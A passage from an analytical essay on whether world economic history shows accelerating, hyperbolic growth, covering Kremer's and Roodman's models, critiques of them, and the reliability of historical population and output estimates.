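With a land share of one third, the acceleration disappears once β exceeds 3. Bloom and colleagues' modern estimate is 3.1, just above this threshold. At that value, a hundredfold increase in population would lower the growth rate by about 14 percent, so growth would be close to exponential and the model could not explain a long acceleration. Garfinkel (2020) makes a similar objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He argues that with newer data for a key parameter, Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth, and that the answer depends on how one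 estimates the parameter.

Changing λ doesn't make a negative B positive. In the long-run formula from the previous section, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so an economist who halves λ must also halve β to match the same modern record. Halving both also halves B, which leaves its sign unchanged.

The estimate of β depends heavily on how research effort is measured. Kremer combined the historical finding that B is about 1 with modern figures of 2 percent growth in technology and 1 percent growth in population, and obtained a β of 0.6 and a λ of 1.2. This β is about a fifth of the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, mainly because Kremer measures research effort by population, while they measure research itself, which has grown much faster. Population is the more natural measure for a society without professional researchers. But the model needs a β that holds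 for farmers trying out seeds, and neither estimate comes from observing them.

The historical data can't determine β and λ separately, only the combination λ − βf. With a land share of one third, a B of 1 could even come from λ = 0 and β = −3. Population would then have no effect on invention, and each idea would make the next ones so much easier that technology accelerated by itself. Kremer rejects this version because a doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such jump in its growth rate.

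### Less land, more machines

A land share of one third is on the high side, as Kremer says. Landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop, and even very poor economies had people who made clothes, built houses and prepared food. More importantly, the simple model includes only people and land, but farmers also use tools, animals and buildings, and the stock of these grows when output grows.

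Roodman's economy from the previous section includes such inputs. People, capital and skills each have a share of 0.3, and fixed resources have the remaining 0.1, so the feedback persists for any β below 10, a limit well above the modern estimates. Kremer's model gives the same limit if we add capital that grows in step with population, since B is then 1 − 0.1β.

Whether modern values of β rule out the old feedback depends on how much of premodern production relied on inputs that nobody could expand. One tenth seems low for a society in which most people farmed. But some of a landlord's share was a return on past work, such as clearing forest, digging ditches and building terraces, so the share of unimproved land must have been smaller than the rent. At β = 3.1, any fixed share below about 0.32 keeps B above zero, but a share just below that limit makes the acceleration too weak to account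 for much. A fixed share of 0.3, for example, gives a B of only 0.07.

Defenders of the feedback don't need B to be as high as 1. Roodman, in a reply to Garfinkel, argued that what matters is whether B is above zero, since growth is hyperbolic at any positive value. Garfinkel agreed. This weaker claim is easier to defend but less informative, because a B of 0.07 and a B of 0.7 imply very different histories.

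### Was it invention that fed more people?

Even if B is above zero, the model could be wrong about the cause. Garfinkel thinks it probably exaggerates the role of new ideas in the farming era. In this view, growth came mainly from clearing land, spreading and gradually improving crops and livestock, building up capital such as draft animals, and finding small improvements through practice. Garfinkel's main example is China between 200 and 1800 CE. Relying on memory of an economic history of the country, Garfinkel attributes a large part of its growth to new crops, reclaimed land and better use of existing resources. Farmers planted an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later American crops such as maize, which would grow where rice and wheat would not. They also drained marshes for paddy fields and terraced hillsides. New machines seem to have mattered much less.

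Land clearing is a problem for the model. A family that clears a new field grows more food even without a new idea. If every family clears land at the same pace, growth is exponential, because a population twice as large clears twice as much land but does not grow at a higher percentage rate. Kremer's equations hold land fixed, so any growth of this kind shows up as invention. Kremer does suggest that settling new land might explain why, in one version of the regression, growth before 200 BCE is higher than population alone predicts. Such settlement would also help explain why growth only doubled when the average population rose thirteenfold.

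Roodman replies to Garfinkel that economists use "technology" for anything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, including its institutions and culture. By that definition, Champa rice and a better way to terrace a hill were both new technology for Chinese farmers, even though they hadn't invented the rice. More people may also mean more societies that try different arrangements, often by accident, and set examples for others.

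The broad definition covers most of Garfinkel's list except land clearing and extra animals. But it also makes the other half of the model harder to satisfy, because the spread of crops and changes in property law now have to speed up as population grows. This is plausible for crops, since more farmers in more places try more seeds. It is less clear for institutions. Garfinkel doubts that they improve through the accumulation of ideas at all, and thinks that deeper structural forces shape them. The arrival of American crops in Europe and Asia is a difficult case for both sides, because it looks like a one-off accident but, as Garfinkel concedes, could also be treated as a result of earlier technological progress.

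Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also replied to Garfinkel, thinks ordinary improvement looks much the same everywhere, with people learning by doing, talking to one another, and getting better at using and refining inherited methods. If so, the small gains that farmers made through practice are the kind of invention the model needs, even though no history book records an inventor. Anton Howes, an economic historian, added that each source of growth eventually runs out. Conquerors run out of land to conquer, and a new tool stops raising growth once every farm has it. Land clearing has the same limit, so it can explain a long period of growth but not accelerating growth, unless something else makes new land usable at an increasing rate.

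Garfinkel also offers an admittedly unfair thought experiment, in which the world of 10,000 BCE has today's population and an Earth large enough to feed it, but only the technology of the time. If ideas get harder to find, these foragers have all the easy discoveries ahead of them, and Kremer's theory implies that they would soon progress faster than we do. The obvious reply is that billions of foragers in small bands couldn't share what they learned, and had no writing, schools or paid researchers. This is reasonable, but it means that some of the acceleration came from changes in how people learned and worked together, not only from population growth.

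## How the historical figures were made and how far they can be trusted

No one measured gross world product before the twentieth century. Economists reconstruct it by multiplying population by average income, and for early dates both numbers are rough. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. His figure for one million BCE is 125,000 people times the same $400. Most early growth was population growth, so the population figures matter most.

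### One atlas and its descendants

Most of the population figures since 10,000 BCE come from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer and Roodman rely on the book for dates back to 10,000 BCE, and Maddison used it extensively for the years before 1500. According to Newberry, the population figures in HYDE, a database of past population and land use, are essentially identical to the book's until the mid-twentieth century.

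For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and Roodman use three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE is an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. Hanson (2000) replaced Deevey's numbers with more recent ones, but Roodman found these no more reliable. One came from genetic evidence about the size of the breeding population from which modern people descend, not the number of people alive at the time. Another, half a million, seems to be an arithmetic error, because the area and density in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million.

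De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, took population figures from Kremer and wrote that another source would have done as well, since nearly all the estimates are close together. The exception was a figure for 5000 BCE about eight times higher than the rest. Roodman likewise finds that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the scholars who made them mostly copied and adjusted one another's figures. Where scholars argue from separate evidence, they disagree much more. According to *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on the ancient historian's blog Book and Sword, serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

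### Half of Iran

*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines where the estimates in McEvedy and Jones's atlas came from. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they had sometimes "pulled the figures out of the sky." They wrote that there were almost no data for Germany until the late Middle Ages and nothing to base a calculation on for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they gave earlier figures for both. Their estimates for Burma start in 400 BCE, though they had only a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and they gave Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800 without explaining why.

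The population growth rates are suspiciously round. Between the years 1 and 1000, population exactly doubles in 35 percent of the countries, and in 63 percent it grows by a multiple of 50 percent, including zero growth. McEvedy and Jones apparently often chose a growth rate first and calculated the population from it.

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries, whereas Kremer and Roodman use world totals. Errors in the estimates for separate countries should partly cancel in a world total, but only if they are independent. If McEvedy and Jones gave many countries the same growth rate because they thought those countries were alike, any mistake in that rate carries over into the total.

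In other places, McEvedy and Jones inferred population from the economy. Their early figures for Poland, for instance, rest on general ideas about how densely people probably lived there. This is a problem for anyone testing Kremer's model, in which better technology supports more people, because McEvedy and Jones sometimes assumed that link to get their numbers.

The figures before 400 BCE rest on even less evidence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If so, that paragraph is the source for about four-fifths of the time since 10,000 BCE. Newberry found that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates of still earlier populations partly on the density of present-day gorillas.

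### Getting out the curve that went in

McEvedy and Jones put world population in the year 1 at 100 million below the agreed figure for the year 1000. They defended this choice, which another author disputed, by saying it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth".

A series built on an assumed pattern can't be evidence for that pattern. Suppose a historian has a good count for 1500, assumes that population had grown by 0.05 percent a year until then, and uses that rate to estimate the population in earlier centuries. A statistician who analyses the series will find that steady growth of 0.05 percent fits it perfectly, but only because the historian assumed that rate.

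McEvedy and Jones assumed exponential growth, so they didn't deliberately build in the acceleration that Kremer found. But because of that assumption, Kremer's critics can't treat a good exponential fit over the premodern centuries as evidence against hyperbolic growth. The low figure for the year 1 also makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it.

For England, Guinnane compares the atlas with better population figures from the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield. They started from the 1841 census and worked back to 1541, using estimates of births, deaths and migration.

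| Period | Growth per year, McEvedy and Jones | Growth per year, Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

McEvedy and Jones show growth slowing steadily, while Wrigley and Schofield show fast growth, then a slight decline, then a recovery. But both series average about 0.23 percent growth a year over the 150 years. The atlas is therefore right about the long-run rate but wrong about how growth varied within the period, even for a country with unusually good records.

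### Income as a function of population

Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and later dates. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison warned that the documentation before 1820 is weaker and "the element of conjecture bigger". Roodman builds on these estimates and assumes 400 dollars for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between Maddison's dates, Roodman assumes that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population, so the two always move together. This gives the wrong answer for the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and probably made the survivors richer. In Roodman's series, average world income falls from 551 dollars in 1300 to 541 in 1400. The error makes little difference to total output, but it means we can't use these figures to learn how income responded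 to population.

De Long inferred income from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about 1,165 dollars more income per person. De Long applied this relationship to Kremer's population figures to estimate incomes back to one million BCE. Roodman doubts that the relationship holds so far back, because it was derived from a period when the world was escaping the Malthusian condition.

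Using De Long's series to test whether growth rises with output is also somewhat circular, because faster population growth itself raises the estimate of output. The effect is modest for most of history, since population growth of 0.1 percent a year adds only about 117 dollars to estimated income.

Comparing the results of De Long's method with Maddison's later estimates gives an idea of the error. De Long's method shows world income rising by 22 percent between the years 1 and 1000, and by 4 percent over the next five centuries. Maddison's estimates show it falling by 3 percent in the first period and rising by 25 percent in the second.

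De Long also published a version with an extra fourfold increase in output since 1800, to allow for goods that no one could buy at any price before then. Roodman leaves this adjustment out because products also improved between 800 and 1800, and no one knows by how much. If we adjust only the modern figures, the acceleration looks larger than it would if we treated both periods alike.

More recent work has improved the figures for Europe more than those for the world. In 2020 the Maddison Project, a group of scholars who continue Maddison's research, revised its figures. Preindustrial Europe now appears richer, and its growth slower, than in the earlier estimates. But the revisions don't include new world totals. When Newberry added up the project's regional figures, the total rose sharply around 1250 and then fell gradually until about 1700, probably because the regions don't cover the whole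 world.

### Counting charcoal

Archaeologists can estimate population growth without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Living things take in radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal or bone by measuring how much is left. More people light more fires and throw away more bones, so if a region has twice as many dated remains from one century as from another, it may have had twice as many people. The method can only estimate relative population size.

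The amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, so each measurement fits a range of years. Researchers use a calibration curve to work out how probable each year is, then add up the probabilities for all the samples from a region. The sum can rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with population:

- Older remains have had longer to decay, so raw counts exaggerate growth.
- Archaeologists take many samples from sites that interest them, such as ceremonial monuments. To correct for this, they often group dates from the same phase of a site and count them once.
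- Irregularities in the calibration curve create false spikes. *A model of long-term population growth*, on Central West Argentina, averages 200 simulations to smooth them out.
- People sometimes burned old wood, which makes a fire look older than it was.
- A farming village may supply no more samples than a foragers' camp, even though more people lived there. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, estimate that each farming settlement had two to eight times as many people.

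Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied the method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. They found that the forager population there grew by 0.041 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. Without the correction for decayed material, the rate is 0.053 percent. Published series for Australia and Europe gave similar rates, although many Europeans were taking up farming at the time. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise long-run population growth. They suggested that the global climate or human biology held it near 0.04 percent for most of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 12,000 years ago.

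This is very close to the average of 0.037 percent a year that Kremer's table implies from 10,000 BCE to the year 1. Zahid and colleagues compared their result with HYDE, which gave 0.043 percent, and treated the agreement as an independent check on radiocarbon dating. But HYDE's early figures are mostly McEvedy and Jones's guesses, so it makes more sense to use the radiocarbon dates to check HYDE. They support its average growth rate, at least for the few regions that archaeologists have sampled well.

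I would put less weight on the finding that farmers and foragers grew equally fast.

The European dates cover about six thousand years. If settlements became two to eight times larger over that time, counting each one equally would understate growth by 0.01 to 0.035 percentage points a year. Correcting for this could nearly double the European rate.

### Booms that did not last

European cemeteries suggest that farming sped up population growth, at least for a while. When women have more children, young people make up a larger share of both the living and the dead. Downey and colleagues calculated what share of the skeletons in 101 cemeteries were aged 5 to 19, leaving out children under five. The median rose from 16 percent before farming to 27 percent after it. The share climbed for about 720 years after farming reached an area and then stayed level for nearly a thousand.

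Few of the cemeteries date from the last centuries before farming, so the starting point is uncertain. The share of young skeletons is also a better guide to births than to population growth, because child deaths may have risen along with births. Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman would have produced growth of 0.04 percent a year, and 4.15 births would have produced twice that. If growth stayed that low, deaths must have risen almost as much as births after even a small lasting rise in births.

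Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, analysed 7,944 radiocarbon dates from twelve regions. The dates suggest that in ten of them, population rose well above its long-run trend after farming arrived and later fell back. Some of the declines were around 30 to 60 percent, as severe as the Black Death, and they didn't match changes in climate. Because the test used an exponential trend, the results are evidence of large swings around steady growth but can't be used to judge whether the trend was accelerating.

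Later studies have found similar swings. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (Kondor, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) reports them in settlement records as well as in radiocarbon dates. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* used 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean and found that population rose from about 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined for about a thousand years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* reports that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about a century after rice farming began.

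A boom like this can occur even when average growth is very slow. A population that triples in 700 years grows by about 0.16 percent a year, four times the rate that Zahid and colleagues found. If it then loses half its people, it ends up only 50 percent larger than it started, which barely raises the average growth rate over several thousand years. But radiocarbon counts are hardest to interpret around the arrival of farming. In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano doubted that the counts can track changes in growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

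### If the figure for the year 1 is wrong

HYDE's world population figures have an estimated uncertainty of 5 percent for 1900, 10 percent for 1800, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and nearly 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. These margins are partly the compilers' judgement.

Even errors this large can't remove the contrast between premodern and modern growth. In Kremer's table, world population grew by about 0.06 percent a year from 1 to 1500 and about 0.6 percent a year from 1800 to 1900. If the earlier rate had also been 0.6 percent, the world would have had only about 50,000 people in the year 1, far fewer than lived in the city of Rome. Income per person also rose much faster after 1800, so the contrast in output growth is even larger.

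The apparent acceleration before 1500 is much less secure. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. If we keep the first and last figures and change only the middle one, the growth rates become:

| World population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.088% |
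| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

Raising Kremer's population figure for the year 1 by 36 percent, about half of HYDE's margin, makes average growth the same in the periods before and after it. Raising it by 50 percent makes growth slow down after the year 1, as Christiano pointed out. The true figure may well be higher than Kremer's, since Maddison, who otherwise followed McEvedy and Jones closely for this period, took larger estimates for Asia from other sources. The figure for 10,000 BCE matters less because its error is spread over ten thousand years. Doubling it only lowers the earlier growth rate from 0.037 to 0.031 percent a year.

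Roodman's estimate of B changes little when all the early figures move up or down together, but errors that differ from one date to the next change the shape of the curve. Roodman also replied to Garfinkel, and accepted that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated statistics may be no more informative than a verbal debate.

Radiocarbon dating helps little with the centuries between 1 and 1500. Archaeologists use it less systematically for periods after prehistory, and the central Mediterranean study reports that its results are harder to interpret from about 2,700 years ago onward. Written records are more promising. Guinnane cites the historian Kent Deng's argument that Chinese official counts could support a reconstruction like the English one, but most of the world has no comparable records from before 1500.

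## Fitting one accelerating curve to 12,000 years of output

In 1960, three researchers fitted the growth law to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and world population is about 8.3 billion, according to the Slovenian news article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. Roodman has since fitted a more careful version of the law to gross world product, and in his preferred version, output becomes infinite in about 2047.

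### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with a contrast between people and fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their numbers level off. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope better with nature and grow faster. To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted this curve:

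$$\text{population} = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(\text{years left until } 2026.87)^{0.99}}$$

This is the growth law with B equal to 1/0.99, or about 1.01, close to the value in Kremer's simple model. The estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7 percent. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper was partly a joke (our descendants would not starve but "be squeezed to death"), but its authors defended the mathematics when demographers attacked it.

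The table compares their curve with the population figures that Roodman uses.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 23.2 billion | 7.6 billion |

For three decades the forecast was, if anything, too low. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Nautilus also quotes a 2026 essay by Birchenall, who found that hyperbolic growth had outperformed the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s. Population dropped below the curve in about 1993. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the same date.

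The growth rate had fallen below the curve's much earlier. On the curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5 percent in 1960, 1.9 percent in 1974 and 2.9 percent in 1993. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and was below the curve's rate by 1974. Population stayed above the curve for nearly twenty more years only because it was already above it when growth fell behind, so anyone checking only the total would have missed the failure until then.

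Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin describes how precisely the data fix the date if population keeps following the law, and leaves out the possibility that it stops. They also calculated that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, and imagined a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. (Population is still growing, partly because people live longer.)

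It's also doubtful that the law held for the whole two thousand years. Yakovenko refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*. He found exponential growth at first, with a doubling time of about 1,400 years, then a gradual acceleration, and hyperbolic growth only from around 1700. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Tiroler Tageszeitung that the 1960 curve agrees unusually well with the data from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trend since the start of farming would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000, when it was actually about 265 million.

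### Adding chance to the growth law

Roodman wanted to check ordinary forecasts more than he wanted to predict a date. Economists who start from present conditions see population growth slowing and income in the richest countries rising steadily, and conclude that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called such reasoning an inside view. They found that forecasts improve when people also take an outside view, by asking how often similar things have happened before. There is only one world economy, so Roodman looked for a simple equation that could reproduce its history, then asked what usually happens next under that equation.

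His equation adds two terms to the growth law:

$$\text{growth rate} = s \times Y^{B} - d + \text{random shock}$$

Here d is depreciation, the rate at which an economy loses whatever makes it productive, as when tools break and people forget skills. The shocks stand for everything from plagues to lucky inventions. They arrive continuously, and each one changes the output from which later growth starts.

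An epidemic that cuts output by a quarter, for example, also cuts the growth rate by about 15 percent if B is 0.55, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. The loss gets larger over time, and a bad century can delay all later growth. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a fixed path and treated each estimate as a separate miss from it, so a plague that pushed population below the path did not make the next estimate any more likely to be low. Roodman instead predicts each figure from the one before it, so a shock carries over.

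Kremer's regressions also start from the population at the beginning of each period, but they add a single random error to average growth over the period. They can't account for how a shock in the first century of a long period changes growth in the rest of it. This matters for data as unevenly spaced as Roodman's, in which the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

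To compare his method with Kremer's, Roodman simulated histories in which he knew the true value of B. His method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's. Roodman accepts that theory guarantees this result, since he used his own model to generate the histories. The test measures how much precision his method adds if the model is right.

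In the improved model, the typical size of a shock, measured in percentage points of growth, rises in proportion to Y to the power B/2. Roodman chose this rule because it gives the equation an exact solution, not because wars and plagues are known to follow it. He warns that the rule may distort the model's estimate of how random economic history has been.

### Infinite output by 2047

Roodman's preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one figure per decade after 1950, plus the figure for 2019. It gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Estimated depreciation is about 0.003 percent a year, indistinguishable from zero. Roodman finds this plausible if the stock that matters most in the long run is ideas, though the rate would be far too low for machines or skills.

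When Roodman started the fitted model from the output of 2019, output became infinite by 2047 in half of the possible futures, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that adding shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but in the fitted model the chance of never reaching it was only about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The simulated pasts vary far more than the simulated futures. In a set of twenty simulations that began in 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a much larger set. Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but jokes that this is worth little. The percentiles are a fairly weak test because he estimated the model from this same history and the simulated outcomes vary enormously.

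The result also depends on which figures he includes.

| First year of data | Figures after 1950 | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 |
| One million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

The spacing of the modern figures matters more than the first 990,000 years. Roodman prefers ten-year steps because annual figures include booms and slumps that soon reverse, and these reversals could lower the estimate of B. His argument is reasonable, and the fits to annual data do worse on his statistical tests. But the choice also moves the date forward by about two decades, more than the margin he gives for it.

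When the data start in one million BCE and are annual for the modern era, the fitted model implies a 97.8 percent chance that humanity never takes off, because early output is so low that depreciation nearly always outweighs growth. Roodman suggests that our ancestors may have been very lucky, since only the descendants of lucky ancestors would be around to fit models. He also offers the simpler explanation that the model leaves out too much, including how population and income balanced each other in poor societies. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly because language, which he thinks changed how ideas spread, had appeared by then.

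Roodman tested the effect of errors in the ancient figures by multiplying the earliest output figures by 0.37, with smaller corrections for later dates. This gave a B of 0.49 and a median date of 2050. Multiplying them by 2.7 instead gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043. Switching to De Long's series had a larger effect. With both series cut off in 2000, De Long's gave a median date of 2022 and Roodman's gave 2031.

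Roodman's series implied infinite output in 2031 with data up to 2000, and in 2047 with data up to 2019. Adding nineteen years of data moved the date sixteen years later, so the expected wait shrank only from 31 years to 28.

Roodman's fits decisively reject exponential growth, but only in the form of a single constant tendency to grow over the entire period, which few people would defend. They do not test whether history consisted of several eras, each with its own steady growth rate.

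### Above the curve, then below it

To see whether particular periods broke with the past, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date and simulated what would come next. Using data up to 1700, he found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included some of the industrial revolution. If the model were right, results would be spread evenly across the percentiles and independent of each other, so three given results would all exceed the 90th percentile only one time in a thousand.

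The results since 1990 are all low. In the preferred fit, which uses the whole series, the percentiles fall steadily from 1960 onward. A statistical test confirms that neighbouring results resemble each other too closely for the misses to be independent shocks.

The reason is easier to see in growth rates. The next table uses Roodman's output figures and preferred parameters. The middle column is the growth rate the equation gives at the start of each period, without shocks.

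| Period | Growth per year from the fitted equation | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

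For a century after 1870, the economy grew much faster than the equation implies, sometimes nearly three times as fast. In the model, this extra growth is due to chance, but its effects are permanent because a larger economy should grow faster. The fitted rate therefore kept rising after 1970 while actual growth fell, and the two crossed around 1980.

We can check the gap in 2019 with the formula for the wait until infinity, which is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. A median wait of 28 years with a B of 0.55 implies a growth rate of

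$$\frac{1}{0.55 \times 28} \approx 6.5\%$$

Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9 percent, less than half the formula's figure. The formula ignores shocks and depreciation, but they don't explain the difference, since the fitted equation itself gives about 7 percent. If we keep B at 0.55 but start from actual growth, output becomes infinite after about 63 years, shortly after 2080. More than thirty years of the difference between the two dates therefore comes from assuming that the world economy was already growing at more than twice its actual rate.

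The model's fitted shocks make recent slow growth look unsurprising only because they exaggerate how erratic the modern economy is. At the output of 2019, they give a single year's growth a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Growth of 2.9 percent is well within that range, so a defender of the model could say that recent decades were unlucky. But in Roodman's data, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent, and shocks as large as the model's would have produced much wider swings.

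Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but says it is hard to know whether this one is permanent or a pause of a century or so. The 1960 population forecast is a discouraging precedent, because population growth fell below that curve in 1974 and has not returned to it. But slower population growth is part of the reason output has grown more slowly, so this precedent is not independent evidence.

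The fit also gets much worse when Roodman fits population and income per person separately. For population, he finds a B of 0.56, about half of one of Kremer's estimates from a similar sample, and a median explosion date of 2175. For income per person, B is 1.70, and the typical simulation that starts in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE. Income per person hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly, which an equation with one variable can't easily reproduce. Total output follows a smooth curve partly because population supplied nearly all the growth before income per person began to rise.

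### What a forecast of infinity can mean

Output can't become infinite, so the fitted equation must fail before 2047, or whatever date it gives for infinite output. It may still describe the past well, though critics could take its eventual failure as proof that it was always wrong. The important questions are how soon it will fail and what will happen then.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population and economic growth both pointed to infinity at about the same time, 2052, give or take ten years. They took this as a sign that the system would start to behave in a qualitatively different way, writing that singularities, the points at which a mathematical quantity becomes infinite, "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compared this to phase transitions in physics, such as a material changing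 state. The equations for a material near its transition can contain infinite quantities, but in a real sample of limited size these only become very large, and then the material behaves differently.

The population forecast fits this description quite well. A change of regime began more than fifty years before the predicted singularity, and Johansen and Sornette thought that humanity might already have entered the transition. The change was gentle, towards smaller families and slower growth, but famine or war on a huge scale would have been a change of regime too. Someone who accepted their interpretation in 1960 would have known that population growth couldn't keep accelerating, but not how the acceleration would end.

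Roodman asks what the model leaves out that would matter more as growth speeds up, and names three things.

The first is delay. Roodman's equation treats innovation as a continuous stream of tiny improvements that spread around the world instantly. That approximation may be close enough when growth is 1 percent a year, but not when it is 1 percent an hour. Real inventions take time, so Ord's argument about delays applies and output stays finite. Roodman recognises, however, that delays only rule out infinite output, and that output could still become enormous.

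His second omission is people's reactions. In the models, fixed rules determine how much of its output a society invests in machines, skills, research and children. People change their plans when circumstances change, and may do so in advance. Ignoring this matters little in a model of steady growth, where circumstances stay much the same, but a lot in one where output doubles every few years. The 1960 forecast left out the same thing when it assumed people would keep having large families.

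Production uses up resources and depends on energy, which reaches the economy from the sun and the earth's interior at a limited rate. Most growth models, including Roodman's main one, leave out these physical limits, so an economy in them can use natural resources forever without depleting them.

To explore the effect of depletion, Roodman went back to his simulated economy that stagnates for a long time and then explodes around 1800. Natural resources had been fixed in that economy, but he now let them regrow by 0.1 percent a year and made each unit of output use up 0.01 units of them. The stock of resources therefore grows when annual output is less than a tenth of the stock and shrinks when output is higher.

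At first the change helps, as resources slowly accumulate and the economy takes off about a thousand years earlier than before. But rapid growth soon pushes output past the point at which resources can recover. The stock of resources plunges, and because the economy can't produce anything without them, output falls to zero almost as fast as it rose.

Roodman hopes this collapse is unrealistic, and there is good reason to think it is. It depends on each unit of output using the same amount of resources however scarce they become, so the simulation corrects the third omission but not the second. People who saw resources running out could use less of them or find substitutes. The simulation is still a counterexample to the claim that accelerating growth must make output infinite. The feedback between output and technology is unchanged and the economy accelerates as before, but output never becomes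 infinite.

This reply leaves the equation as a possible description of the past. Explosive growth also doesn't require infinite output. With B at 0.55, growth of 3 percent a year would rise to 30 percent by the time output was about 66 times today's. Starting from the 7 percent in Roodman's fit, growth would reach 30 percent at only about 14 times the output of 2019. Critics who rely on physical limits therefore have to argue that those limits would take effect before output grew that much, which doesn't follow from the impossibility of infinite output.

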